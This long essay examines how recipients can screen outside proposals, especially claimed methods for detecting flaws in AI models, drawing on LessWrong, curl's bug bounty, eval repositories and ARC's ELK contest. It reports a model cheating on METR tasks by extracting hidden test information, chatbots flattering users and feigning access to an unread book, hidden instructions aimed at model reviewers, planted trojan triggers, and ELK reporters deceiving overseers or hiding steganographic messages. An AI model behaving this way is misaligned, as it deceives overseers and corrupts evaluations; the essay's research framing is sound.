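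In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. The first was that the authors had not used TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. He named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, as rare false alarms. Other signs concern the argument itself, such as a conflict with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention, or an approach that would also prove something much stronger that is probably false.

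Both lists mix signs of bad presentation with signs of bad reasoning. A reader can spot bad presentation in seconds, but it reflects the writer's education more than the merit of the claim. Bad reasoning is better evidence against the claim, but only a reader who knows the subject will notice it.

### LessWrong's rules

Newcomers regularly submit theories to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI safety. A 2025 policy barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text in their submissions. Established users who wrote with AI help had to add significant value of their own and vouch for everything they posted. As a rough guideline, they were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 3,000-word essay takes at least an hour, which restores some of the effort of making a claim, at least for people who follow the guideline.

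LessWrong has since changed the policy, and authors now have to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light edits and tidied-up dictation don't need a label. The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised them, the reader learns something only if someone was actually surprised. This matters even more when someone writes in a letter, "I ran the method on twelve models and it was right about eleven."

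When a user complained that the rule was too strict, a moderator replied that the site was getting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and that the moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly a minute per post. The alternative was to spend however many hours it took to work out which ideas had merit. The moderator linked to twelve posts from the previous 12 hours and invited the user to read them.

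A reader can recognise a proposal's style in a minute but needs longer to judge its method. The moderators accept that they will lose some good ideas, because they think the site would soon collapse under a looser rule unless the site changed how voting works. They are probably right about a public forum, where a flood of bad posts drives away the people who would read the good ones. A laboratory's inbox has no audience to lose, so a laboratory can be more patient.

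### The curl bug bounty

In 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws. The bounty had always attracted people hoping for easy money, and at one point 65.3% of reports were "not even a bug", according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. In 2025 the quality fell further. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as AI slop, his term for worthless reports written by language models. By early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities.

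He tried several filters. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly worked to some degree. He also considered charging a refundable fee for each report but found it too hostile for an open project. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the bounty program would close at the end of January.

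Fewer reports came in at first. In his weekly update of 12 February 2026, Stenberg said it was too early to draw conclusions, since curl had also moved its reporting to a different website, where some slop had already appeared. After the project moved back in March, still without paying for reports, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports identified genuine vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI.

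Ending the bounty may have discouraged the worst reporters, but it doesn't explain why the remaining reports became so good. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause. Skilled users had got good results from such tools even while the bounty was receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. In an October 2025 update, Stenberg wrote that two specialised AI tools had listed 809 possible issues in curl's code, and that the project had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, not all of which were security flaws.

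If each report takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours to read, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reading for each genuine vulnerability when 5% of reports were genuine, and about 10 to 80 hours when 15–16% were. Yet the team was under more strain than before. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. Genuine reports also create work after they are read, because the team has to write a fix and a public warning. A recipient may therefore still run out of hours even when a higher share of reports is genuine and each discovery takes less reading.

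The curl project therefore stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. The announcement, in Stenberg's *Category Archives*, asked everyone else to wait until August. The maintainers feared a very large number of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg's update of 8 August records only seven that week, one of them genuine. He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog's archive, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. A report that arrived after the break led curl to bring forward its October release to fix a severe flaw. Anyone without a support contract who found a flaw like that in early July would have had to wait about a month to report it.

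A recipient who set a fixed policy on AI-assisted reports in July 2025, when most of them looked worthless, would have been badly wrong nine months later. Stenberg received another worthless AI-generated report in August 2026. But by that autumn he was arguing against people who told him to ignore anything made with AI, because every recent report had involved AI and many described real flaws.

AI tools have become good at writing small programs that trigger a reported bug, so a maintainer can check the report by running one. Proposals for general detection methods may not improve in the same way, because someone who claims to detect sandbagging in any model has no equally simple test to send. Better tools may make these proposals better written without making many more of them valid.

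### How much time a skim saves

An example with invented figures shows how much the base rate of sound proposals matters. Suppose a laboratory receives 200 proposals, of which 2 are sound. A skim takes 10 minutes and a full check takes 20 hours. The skim passes 80% of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones, and the laboratory fully checks whatever passes. The second column gives the results for 2,000 proposals, of which still only 2 are sound.

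| | 200 proposals | 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent skimming | 33 hours | 333 hours |
| Sound proposals that pass | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unsound proposals that pass | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Time spent on full checks | 230 hours | 2,030 hours |
| Total time per sound proposal found | about 165 hours | about 1,480 hours |
| The same if the laboratory checks everything | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

In the first case, skimming cuts the staff time needed for the search to about a twelfth, but misses one sound proposal in five. In the second case, the skim is just as accurate, but each discovery takes nine times as much staff time as in the first because the laboratory has to get through many more bad proposals. If a working method is worth 5,000 hours of staff time, as in the earlier example about when to read, the laboratory should stop even skimming once it receives more than about 6,800 proposals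 for every 2 sound ones.

Most of the time goes on unsound proposals that get past the skim. Each unsound proposal takes 10 minutes to skim and, on average, another hour to check fully, because one in 20 passes the skim and then takes 20 hours to check. A slower skim can therefore save time overall. If a 20-minute skim passed only 2.5% of unsound proposals and still passed 80% of sound ones, the time spent per discovery would fall from about 165 hours to about 125 in the first case, and from about 1,480 to about 1,060 in the second.

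### What surface signs miss

The example assumes that a skim can tell sound proposals from unsound ones reasonably well. Language models have made this harder by removing many of the signs people used to rely on. A chatbot doesn't write in capitals unless someone asks it to, and it readily produces TeX and a list of references. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy wrote that AI-written submissions had already become much harder to recognise within a month or two. Aaronson's signs of bad reasoning are more durable, because polishing the prose with a model doesn't remove a conflict with a known theorem.

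Surface signs can also count against people who think clearly but write badly. One LessWrong user, who relied on a chatbot to turn their thoughts into "normal speak", compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The one written with the chatbot's help had 13 upvotes and the one without had 1. Two comments prove very little, but they illustrate the choice such people may face between losing readers by writing unaided and breaking the rules by getting help.

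Verbosity has also become a poor guide. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, but he says they are typically accurate. He prefers reports that begin with a person's brief explanation of the problem. A recipient can likewise ask the proposer to explain in a paragraph, in their own words, what the method does and what result it gave. Someone who understands the method can do this easily, and it gives the reader something better than style to judge.

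A recipient can't easily find out how many sound proposals a filter loses. In the first case above, the skim rejects about 188 proposals, of which on average 0.4 are sound. Fully checking ten of the rejects would take 200 hours and almost certainly find no sound proposals, even if the filter were terrible. A quicker test would borrow the idea behind Peters and Ceci's study. The laboratory could take a few published methods that are known to work, rewrite them as letters from unknown proposers, and slip them into the pile. If the readers reject most of them, the filter is too harsh.

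### Letting a language model read first

A laboratory could have a language model skim the proposals, since it would not get tired after reading many of them. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well models do this, but curl's experience with AI tools that search for flaws is at least relevant, because those tools also have to identify which of their findings matter.

In May 2026 curl received a report on its code from Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, Stenberg's team accepted one. Three were false alarms about documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. That November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created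 the flaw it described.

The service correctly found a problem in 41 of the 45 cases but greatly overstated how much most of them mattered. The team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which may explain part of the disagreement. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at making this distinction. Even so, a first reader's main job is to judge whether a proposal deserves attention, and a model that rates nearly everything as important would pass too many on for a full check.

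If a model skimmed proposals as accurately as a human reader and took no staff time, the time spent per discovery among 2,000 proposals would fall only from about 1,480 hours to about 1,270. If the model passed 10% of unsound proposals instead of 5%, that time would rise to about 2,500 hours. A proposer can also ask a similar model to rewrite the letter until it gets a favourable answer, or hide instructions to the model in the text.

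Models are probably more useful for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a letter gives the procedure, names the models tested and reports any false alarms. A person can confirm each answer in seconds. A model could also recheck rejected letters. Stenberg describes something similar in a post about keeping humans in control of curl's code. He says AI reviewers have not been able to replace human ones, but they often find another problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have no more objections.

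### What a cheap appeal adds

Another way to recover lost proposals is to let people appeal. If rejected proposers could get a second skim just by asking, most would ask. A second skim of the 188 rejects in the first case, with the same accuracy, would recover 0.32 sound proposals on average and take about 226 hours, including the full checks. That is about 700 hours per sound proposal recovered. The return would probably be worse in practice, because a second reader would tend to be put off by the same things as the first.

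Appeals work better if they require something that is easy for a proposer with a sound method and tedious for the rest. For example, the laboratory might ask for the method's results on five models that the laboratory chooses. If three-quarters of the proposers with sound methods did this, but only a tenth of the others, the same second skim would take about 110 hours per extra discovery, less than each discovery took in the first round.

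Software projects publish security flaws under standard identifiers called CVEs, and the curl project can issue its own. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug in how it checked website certificates but decided the bug was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg recounts that MITRE asked for curl's reasons in February, May and June. He gave nearly the same answer each time, with a link to the original discussion, and MITRE upheld curl's decision on 24 June.

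Stenberg was plainly irritated, but he needed only three short replies to answer the appeal, because the team had already argued the matter out and could point to the record. It was the first dispute since curl gained the power to issue CVEs, and curl had published 57 in that time. A recipient who writes down a one-line reason for each rejection can answer most appeals with as little effort.

An appeals process can also make the first decision more careful. In the autumn of 2026 the curl team discussed dismissing all minor vulnerabilities to save time. Stenberg explains that they decided against it because someone else would then issue CVEs for any genuine ones through the appeals process. Instead, they moved minor reports to a public page, where anyone can dispute a verdict and the team will look again if the argument is convincing.

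## Turning the proposal into a claim that can fail

A proposal that gets past a first reading is often still too vague to test. Suppose a proposer claims that a method "reveals what a model is really hiding". If the method turns up something strange, the proposer counts it as a success. If it turns up nothing, the proposer can say that the model had nothing to hide, or hid it too well for the method to find. No result could count against the method, so there is no point in running a trial.

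The proposer has to make the claim precise. If the recipient fills in the gaps, they will be testing their own version of the method. If that version fails, the proposer could fairly object that it was not the method they meant.

### What the proposer should supply

Before anyone else spends effort on a detection method, the proposer should put seven things in writing:

1. **The flaw.** What harmful property does the method detect? Two people who knew everything about a model should be able to agree on whether it has the flaw.
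2. **The models covered.** What kinds and sizes of model does the claim include, and does the method need only a chat window or also the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training?
3. **The procedure.** This includes every prompt, setting and piece of software, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it.
4. **The decision rule.** How does the output become a verdict of "flawed" or "clean"?
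5. **The expected error rates.** What true-positive and false-positive rates does the proposer predict?
6. **The failing result.** What outcome would make the proposer agree that the claim is wrong?
7. **The comparison.** What can existing methods already do about this flaw, and what does the new one add?

A proposer with a definite method can probably write most of this in an afternoon, though the comparison takes some reading. Someone who can't write it probably doesn't have a method yet. A proposer who wants to keep the procedure secret can still commit to the other six items and let the recipient judge the method by its verdicts, but nobody else can rerun it.

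Proposers tend to underestimate how much detail the procedure needs. Researchers usually run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and manages its working memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of a long interaction available to the model. Two people could give the same model the same tasks and get different results because only one used compaction. The amount of computing a model is allowed to use on each task can also change its score.

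The decision rule has to cover awkward cases. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR found that the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. A detection method will also have awkward cases, such as a model that refuses to answer or a conversation that breaks off halfway. If the proposer decides how to count these after seeing the results, the choice can easily turn a failure into a success.

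The threshold for failure should allow for bad luck. Suppose a proposer expects the method to flag 80% of flawed models and 10% of clean ones, and agrees to a trial on ten of each. Requiring exactly eight correct alarms and one false one would be too strict, so the two sides might agree that the method fails if it flags fewer than six of the flawed models or more than two of the clean ones. A method as good as the proposer expects would then pass about nine times in ten, and one that flagged models by coin toss would pass about one time in fifty.

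The comparison is needed because a claim can be precise, new and true but still useless. A LessWrong commenter gives the example of a theory that a particular classroom has 20 people in it. Nobody has published it, and anyone can check it by counting, but no researcher needs to know. A method that catches the same trojans as an existing one, using the same resources and raising as many false alarms, has a similar problem.

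### Advice for people who worked with a chatbot

Many proposers now develop their ideas in long conversations with a language model that tells them they have made a breakthrough. The LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025) suggested three steps for people in this position in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*.

The user should first show the idea to a leading model that has not seen it before, with memory and personalisation turned off, and ask for a critical analysis. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal that the idea is the user's own, since models often flatter the person they are talking to. It covers errors, novelty, and whether this looks like real research or the work of someone a model has fooled. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. They shouldn't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them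 to ignore it.

Readers who tried this got mixed results. One submitted a deliberately crackpot essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. eggsyntax replied to another commenter that Gemini flattered too readily even with the prompt, and planned to stop recommending it. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes how the later Gemini 3.0 called a paper a breakthrough, then reversed that assessment as soon as the writer pointed out earlier work. Current models may do better, but praise from a fresh model is weak evidence if bad ideas also get it. Specific objections are more useful because the proposer can check them. One commenter also recommends asking a model to search for earlier work instead of asking whether the idea is new, since models call ideas new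 too readily.

Next, the proposer should state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could show it to be false, preregister the prediction and the analysis, and then run the experiment. Preregistering means putting a dated plan on record before collecting data, which anyone can do for free on the Open Science Framework website. For a detection method, the plan would contain most of the seven items above, especially the decision rule and the result that would count as failure.

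If the idea survives, the proposer should write the shortest and clearest account they can. It should link to the fresh model's critique, the preregistration, the raw data and the analysis, and explain in one sentence why the result matters. eggsyntax warns that telling scientists at length how important an idea is makes them less likely to take it seriously.

Another LessWrong user, Charlie Steiner, objected to the claim that ideas need a hypothesis and an experiment to "qualify as science". He pointed out that scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and look for simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. Someone can also work out a hypothesis and a test and leave others to run it. Steiner worried that outsiders would see the requirements as a way to exclude them or win an argument. He thought a fairer question was whether the person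 had worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists, which includes knowing the state of the art. But he agreed that the steps are a great way to convince people without making them do much work.

eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the advice. The reply was that many of the ideas in question are vague descriptions that can't predict anything, and people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. eggsyntax asked for ways to avoid discouraging valid work without offering such a tempting excuse.

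Steiner is right about science in general, but his exceptions rarely help someone who claims to have a working detection method. That claim is already a prediction that the method will give the right verdict on models it hasn't been tried on. The exceptions are more useful to someone who has noticed a strange behaviour or thought of a new kind of flaw. That person can offer it as an observation or a question, without claiming to be able to detect it. Steiner's point about leaving the experiment to others also matters, because some proposers can't afford to train models with planted flaws but can still write down exactly what someone else should test.

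### Project Confide

Project Confide, a proposal that LessWrong rejected automatically, comes fairly close to making a claim that can fail. Its author wants to detect concealed misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that a model hides when it recognises a test. One language model would talk to the suspect model, and another would then check the transcript for signs of disclosure.

The author plans to validate the method in two stages. The first would test it on a model with a known planted behaviour and on a clean model, to measure its true-positive and false-positive rates. The second would apply it to a real model and use the false-positive rate to interpret the findings. The proposal reports no results, and the author acknowledges that the idea still needs testing.

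| Required item | What the proposal supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Concealed misalignment in a model that can recognise tests | Which aims or behaviours count |
| The models covered | Any model under evaluation, with no change to it during the test | Kinds, sizes and the access needed |
| The procedure | A role for each model and the order of the two stages | Full prompts, the choice of models, and the number and length of conversations |
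| The decision rule | Four categories for possible disclosures, from genuine ones to deflection | How many disclosures, and of which kinds, make a model "flawed" |
| The expected error rates | A plan to measure both rates | Any predicted figures |
| The failing result | Nothing | A result that would make the author give up the claim |
| The comparison | A contrast with earlier work that questions models directly | A test of both methods on the same models |

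This proposal is stronger than any letter that offers only striking transcripts, because it includes a plan to measure false alarms as well as successes. But the author overstates how unusual this is by claiming that almost no current alignment evaluation is checked against known answers. Taylor and colleagues ran such a check in their sandbagging exercise.

Without a decision rule, nobody can calculate either error rate. For example, it is unclear whether one "implicit signal" that the reading model finds in a long conversation with a clean model counts as a false alarm. It is also unclear whether the rates would be per model or per conversation. If the author counts models, a single clean model gives a false-positive rate of either 0% or 100%. Counting fifty conversations with it would give a finer figure, but only for that model.

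The method also works only if a model clever enough to cheat on ordinary tests fails to recognise this conversation as a test, which the validation plan doesn't test. A planted model might disclose its behaviour because nobody trained it to be suspicious, in which case catching it would be little evidence that the method works on a suspicious model. One could check this assumption by training the planted models to hide the behaviour whenever they suspect a test.

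A version that could fail might read as follows, with invented figures. "We will train ten of 20 copies of one named open model to recommend insecure software whenever their input suggests that nobody is checking. We will hold five conversations with each of the 20 copies, using the attached prompts. We will flag a copy as flawed if the reading model marks a genuine disclosure in at least two of its conversations. We expect to flag eight of the trained copies and one of the others. We will withdraw the claim if we flag fewer than six of the trained copies or more than two of the others." This claim is much narrower than the original, but a recipient could decide whether it was worth testing.

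### A test anyone can rerun

A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a much simpler test of whether AI models would admit that they couldn't answer a question. The writer bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, a 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The book had a print run of 2,000 copies, and the writer found no sign that anyone had digitised it. The writer then told GPT-5.6 Sol, "I'm reading this book," and asked what it thought of the biographer's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

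The model replied that the biographer had been slightly generous and suggested reasons why, without mentioning that it had no access to the book. The author got similar answers at every reasoning setting, from "Light" to "Extra High". When the author also asked for humility and no unsupported claims, the model disclosed this lack of access at only one setting.

This test has most of what Project Confide lacks. The post gives the exact prompt, names the model and settings, and links to the responses. The decision rule is almost obvious, because a reader can see whether the model admits that it hasn't read the book. An admission would count against the author's claim. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test in a few minutes without trusting the author or owning the book.

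The author withheld only what the biography says about Fry's cricket, so that they could use the test on future models. Readers therefore have to find a copy of the biography to confirm that the model's comments were also wrong. The post itself may still spoil the test, since a later model could find it online and learn how to answer.

The test is easy to rerun, but one question about one book can't show how often models behave this way. A fuller version would ask about many obscure books and some that the model can read, to check that it doesn't deny access to those too. The author also acknowledges two explanations for the answers: the model may not know what it doesn't know, or it may know but have learned in training to conceal it. Rerunning the prompt can't show which is correct.

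### What open repositories accept

Someone with a test like this can also offer it to a public repository, a shared collection of tests that anyone can run. The maintainers have had to set rules for what strangers must provide, and they have changed those rules as submissions have grown.

The submission rules for OpenAI Evals, created in 2023, mainly covered format. OpenAI asked contributors to supply their questions in a standard file and use an existing scoring template, and did not accept tests with custom code. The same test was supposed to give similar results each time it was run on the same model, so anyone who changed a test had to give it a new version number. If a language model did the scoring, OpenAI recommended including human verdicts on the same answers to show how often the model agreed with people. Project Confide could use the same check for the model that reads its transcripts.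 OpenAI did not promise to accept every test that met these rules.

The repository seems to have become inactive. In May 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded no changes since the previous December. OpenAI also offers a separate hosted service for building and running tests, but plans to shut it down on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

Inspect Evals is a collection of tests built on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. According to its *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, the maintainers used to look for tests that filled a gap in the collection and had published results to check against. The *Technical Contribution Guide* still lists similar preferences for a clear scope and scoring method, and for results from at least one leading model. A maintainer can then run the test and see whether the numbers roughly match. This check takes little effort,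 and any proposer who has run their own method can supply the results it needs.

The guide also prioritises tests from major laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. The maintainers generally turn down tests that an individual designed and nobody else has published or adopted, without strong evidence that they are credible and useful. This is hard to reconcile with Merton's norm that scientists should judge claims regardless of who makes them. In their defence, the maintainers offer to discuss such ideas and give feedback, and adoption by others is some evidence that a test works.

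By 2026 the collection had more than 120 tests, too many for the maintainers to check and maintain in one place. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that users want reliable tests, but that thorough checks on every submission create too much friction for contributors. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting the code for new tests and opened a register of tests that contributors keep in their own public repositories. Each entry points to a fixed version of the code, so the test can't change unnoticed.

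Getting onto the register is much easier. Automatic checks confirm that the code exists and that the name is not taken. Claude, a language model, then checks whether the test has questions and a scoring method, whether the description matches the code, and whether the code is safe to run. Inspect Evals no longer requires contributors to follow its guidelines on validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The maintainers plan to show how well each test follows the guidelines and let users decide how much that matters. Being on the register is therefore evidence that a test is available and probably runs, but not that its results mean what its author thinks.

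The maintainers have become stricter about changes to the collection itself. By *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (UK AI Security Institute, November 2026), they accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault in a test must report it and upload logs of runs that show the fault.

None of these rules requires error rates on flawed and clean models, because most tests in these collections score a model on some ability or behaviour. Someone proposing a detection method has to supply more than the repositories require.

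### Transcripts and failed attempts

Some researchers want much fuller disclosure. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims that language models have made scientific discoveries often can't be refuted. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a "discovery" was already there. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Without a transcript, nobody can tell how much of the work the humans did through their prompts. The model's success rate is also unknown unless the failed attempts are reported.

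Mossel wants scientists to accept such a discovery only if the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model, and the full log of prompts and responses are public. Even a careful study by Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao, which applied the AI system AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems, falls short of this standard. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame, but objects that the researchers did not publish the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing cost.

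These demands are too strong as a general test of whether a claim can be refuted. In one of Mossel's own examples, DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and outside experts examined the structures and showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Similarly, a recipient can show that a detection method gives wrong verdicts without knowing how the model involved was trained. A proposer who tests a commercial chatbot usually has no access to its weights or training data, so requiring them would exclude almost every outsider.

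The proposer should keep all the transcripts, with the date and exact model version. If the company later changes the model, they may be the only remaining evidence of how the earlier version behaved. Where possible, the proposer should also try the method on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, because a saved copy doesn't change.

Failed attempts matter because a proposer who tries enough versions of a worthless method will eventually find one that seems to work. A method that guesses at random whether each of ten models is flawed has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the proposer tries 20 such versions on the same models, and each guesses independently, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is about 68%. A letter that describes only the best version would look impressive and could do so without containing a false statement.

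The proposer should therefore report how many versions they tried and what happened to the others. Many people won't have kept count, particularly if they adjusted the method over months of conversation with a chatbot. They can still stop changing the current version, write down its decision rule and the result that would count as failure, and then test it on models they didn't use to develop it.

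## Looking for a counterexample before running an experiment

Once a proposer has written down the procedure and the decision rule, either side can check the proposal without running any models, by trying to describe one model on which the method would give the wrong verdict. This may take five minutes or an afternoon, while a trial can take weeks.

Suppose a proposer claims that a method can find any hidden flaw in any chatbot. The method asks the chatbot 200 unusual questions and flags it if its answers differ too much from those of similar models. But a chatbot could have a trojan that makes it leak private data whenever a message contains a particular string of 40 random characters. None of the 200 questions contains that string, so the chatbot's answers look ordinary and it passes. This one exception disproves the claim, and nobody has to build the chatbot to show it, because researchers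 already know how to plant such triggers.

### What one case can refute

A statistical claim is harder to refute. If a proposer says that a method finds most trojans in small image models, a single miss proves little, because even a method that catches 80% of trojans will miss one in five. The counterexample has to cover a whole class of trojans. For instance, the recipient might notice that the method can find only triggers that occupy a small patch of the picture, such as a yellow square in one corner, and will miss any that slightly tint the whole picture. If 30% of the trojans use a tint, the true-positive rate can't be above 70%. The original claim could still be true, but the proposer should now claim only to find patch triggers, which may still be worth doing.

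The 30% figure is only safe to use if attackers don't know about the method. Attackers who know about it will choose a tint every time. Researchers have broken many published machine-learning defences by adapting to them in this way.

A counterexample must be specific. It can be an imagined model that has the flaw, as the proposer defined it, but that the method would miss, or one without the flaw that the method would flag. Either way, the model must be of a kind that the claim covers, and the critic must be able to explain why the method, followed as written, would misjudge it. The proposer can fairly ignore "A clever enough model could fool you" because it doesn't explain how. By contrast, a critic could point out that a method that flags any chatbot whose answers change when someone rewords the question would flag nearly all chatbots, including ones without the flaw.

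### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend, has used such exchanges as its main research method. Early in 2022 it paid strangers to join in on a problem about "latent knowledge", information that a model uses but does not report.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The footage would look perfect, but to forecast it, the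 predictor must have calculated at some step that the screen would go up.

ARC wanted a way to train another component, the reporter, to read those calculations and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Its researchers treat the search for a method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails.

The builder first suggests training the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure of the right answer, and hoping that it stays truthful in complicated ones. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to translate the predictor's calculations honestly, or might just as well learn to work out what a person watching the footage would say. People are right in the simple cases, so both kinds of reporter score perfectly. They differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the answer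 matters. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical in which someone asks a model of the second kind whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes.

The builder next proposes that a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then supply the true answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. The breaker then imagines a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could devise. This reporter would get all the new training cases right but miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. If the builder proposes AI assistants that teach people the missing physics, the breaker answers that teaching it might take far more computing than training the predictor did. ARC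 wanted a strategy that required only a little extra computing, because otherwise some developers would skip it.

Christiano and colleagues require that, to win, the breaker describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to know that it is wrong. The builder can object that the case contradicts itself or is physically impossible, and can ask the breaker for more details. The builder cannot reject a case merely because it is unlikely.

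### The contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that withstood every counterexample on a published list. A strategy could win without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), as long as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed a new counterexample to break it. When ARC posted another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to withstand that one too.

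ARC also asked for proposals precise enough that its researchers could see how to carry out the strategy without wondering what the proposer meant. Proposers could send a rough outline first. ARC said it would try to reply with one of five short verdicts, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". One of the five was that ARC couldn't easily understand the proposal. ARC warned that it might run out of time if it received too many submissions.

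In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals submitted before 14 January by 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of those people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The contest closed on 15 February. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals in all, for which ARC awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. There was about one prize for every six proposals, and the average prize was roughly $7,800. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had set aside for an especially promising new idea or one that took a new idea to break.

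### One proposal, its counterexample and its repair

The most popular prize-winning idea, which ARC credits to 16 people or teams, was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. For example, the second AI might have to guess the state of the predictor's internal calculations using only the reporter's answers. A reporter that imitates a human viewer gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a perfect fake is on camera, so the second AI learns nothing from them that it couldn't learn from the footage. A truthful reporter distinguishes the two cases, so it should get a higher reward.

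ARC's counterexample was a reporter that passes secret messages to the second AI. It could keep saying that the diamond is safe but vary the wording, so that "Yes, it is there" and "It is still there" mean different things. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography. The reporter could also encode messages in its replies to questions that people can't answer. ARC thought these channels would nearly always be available, so proposals that failed against this counterexample got only an honorable mention.

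Many proposers had closed these loopholes. Some allowed only a small set of possible answers, or removed differences in wording that didn't affect the meaning. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

To beat the repaired version, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message by choosing which consistent story to tell. In ARC's first example, the reporter could describe events on the dark side of the moon however it liked, since nothing on camera would contradict it. Proposers could prevent this by banning irrelevant questions. But if people think someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering occurred. The reporter could choose its answers about those facts to send its message.

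ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computing. It called this a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals it could counter only by making that assumption. The repair had not produced a working strategy, but the remaining objection now required assuming much more.

ARC credits Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, with a different idea: penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the events barely change. For example, if a thief puts up the screen slightly faster each time, a human viewer goes abruptly from noticing the theft to missing it. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would have to jump too.

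### What came of it

The contest did not solve the problem. ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how similar the proposals would be, and could sort about 90% of them into families by the counterexamples that applied. Someone who receives many proposals may therefore be able to answer a large share of them with a short list of written counterexamples.

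According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an EA Forum post that encouraged people to enter, the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. A failed proposal can still help with that, since it shows how someone thinks. One entrant said they got the most out of the exchanges between builder and breaker in ARC's report. Holden Karnofsky, who would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest.

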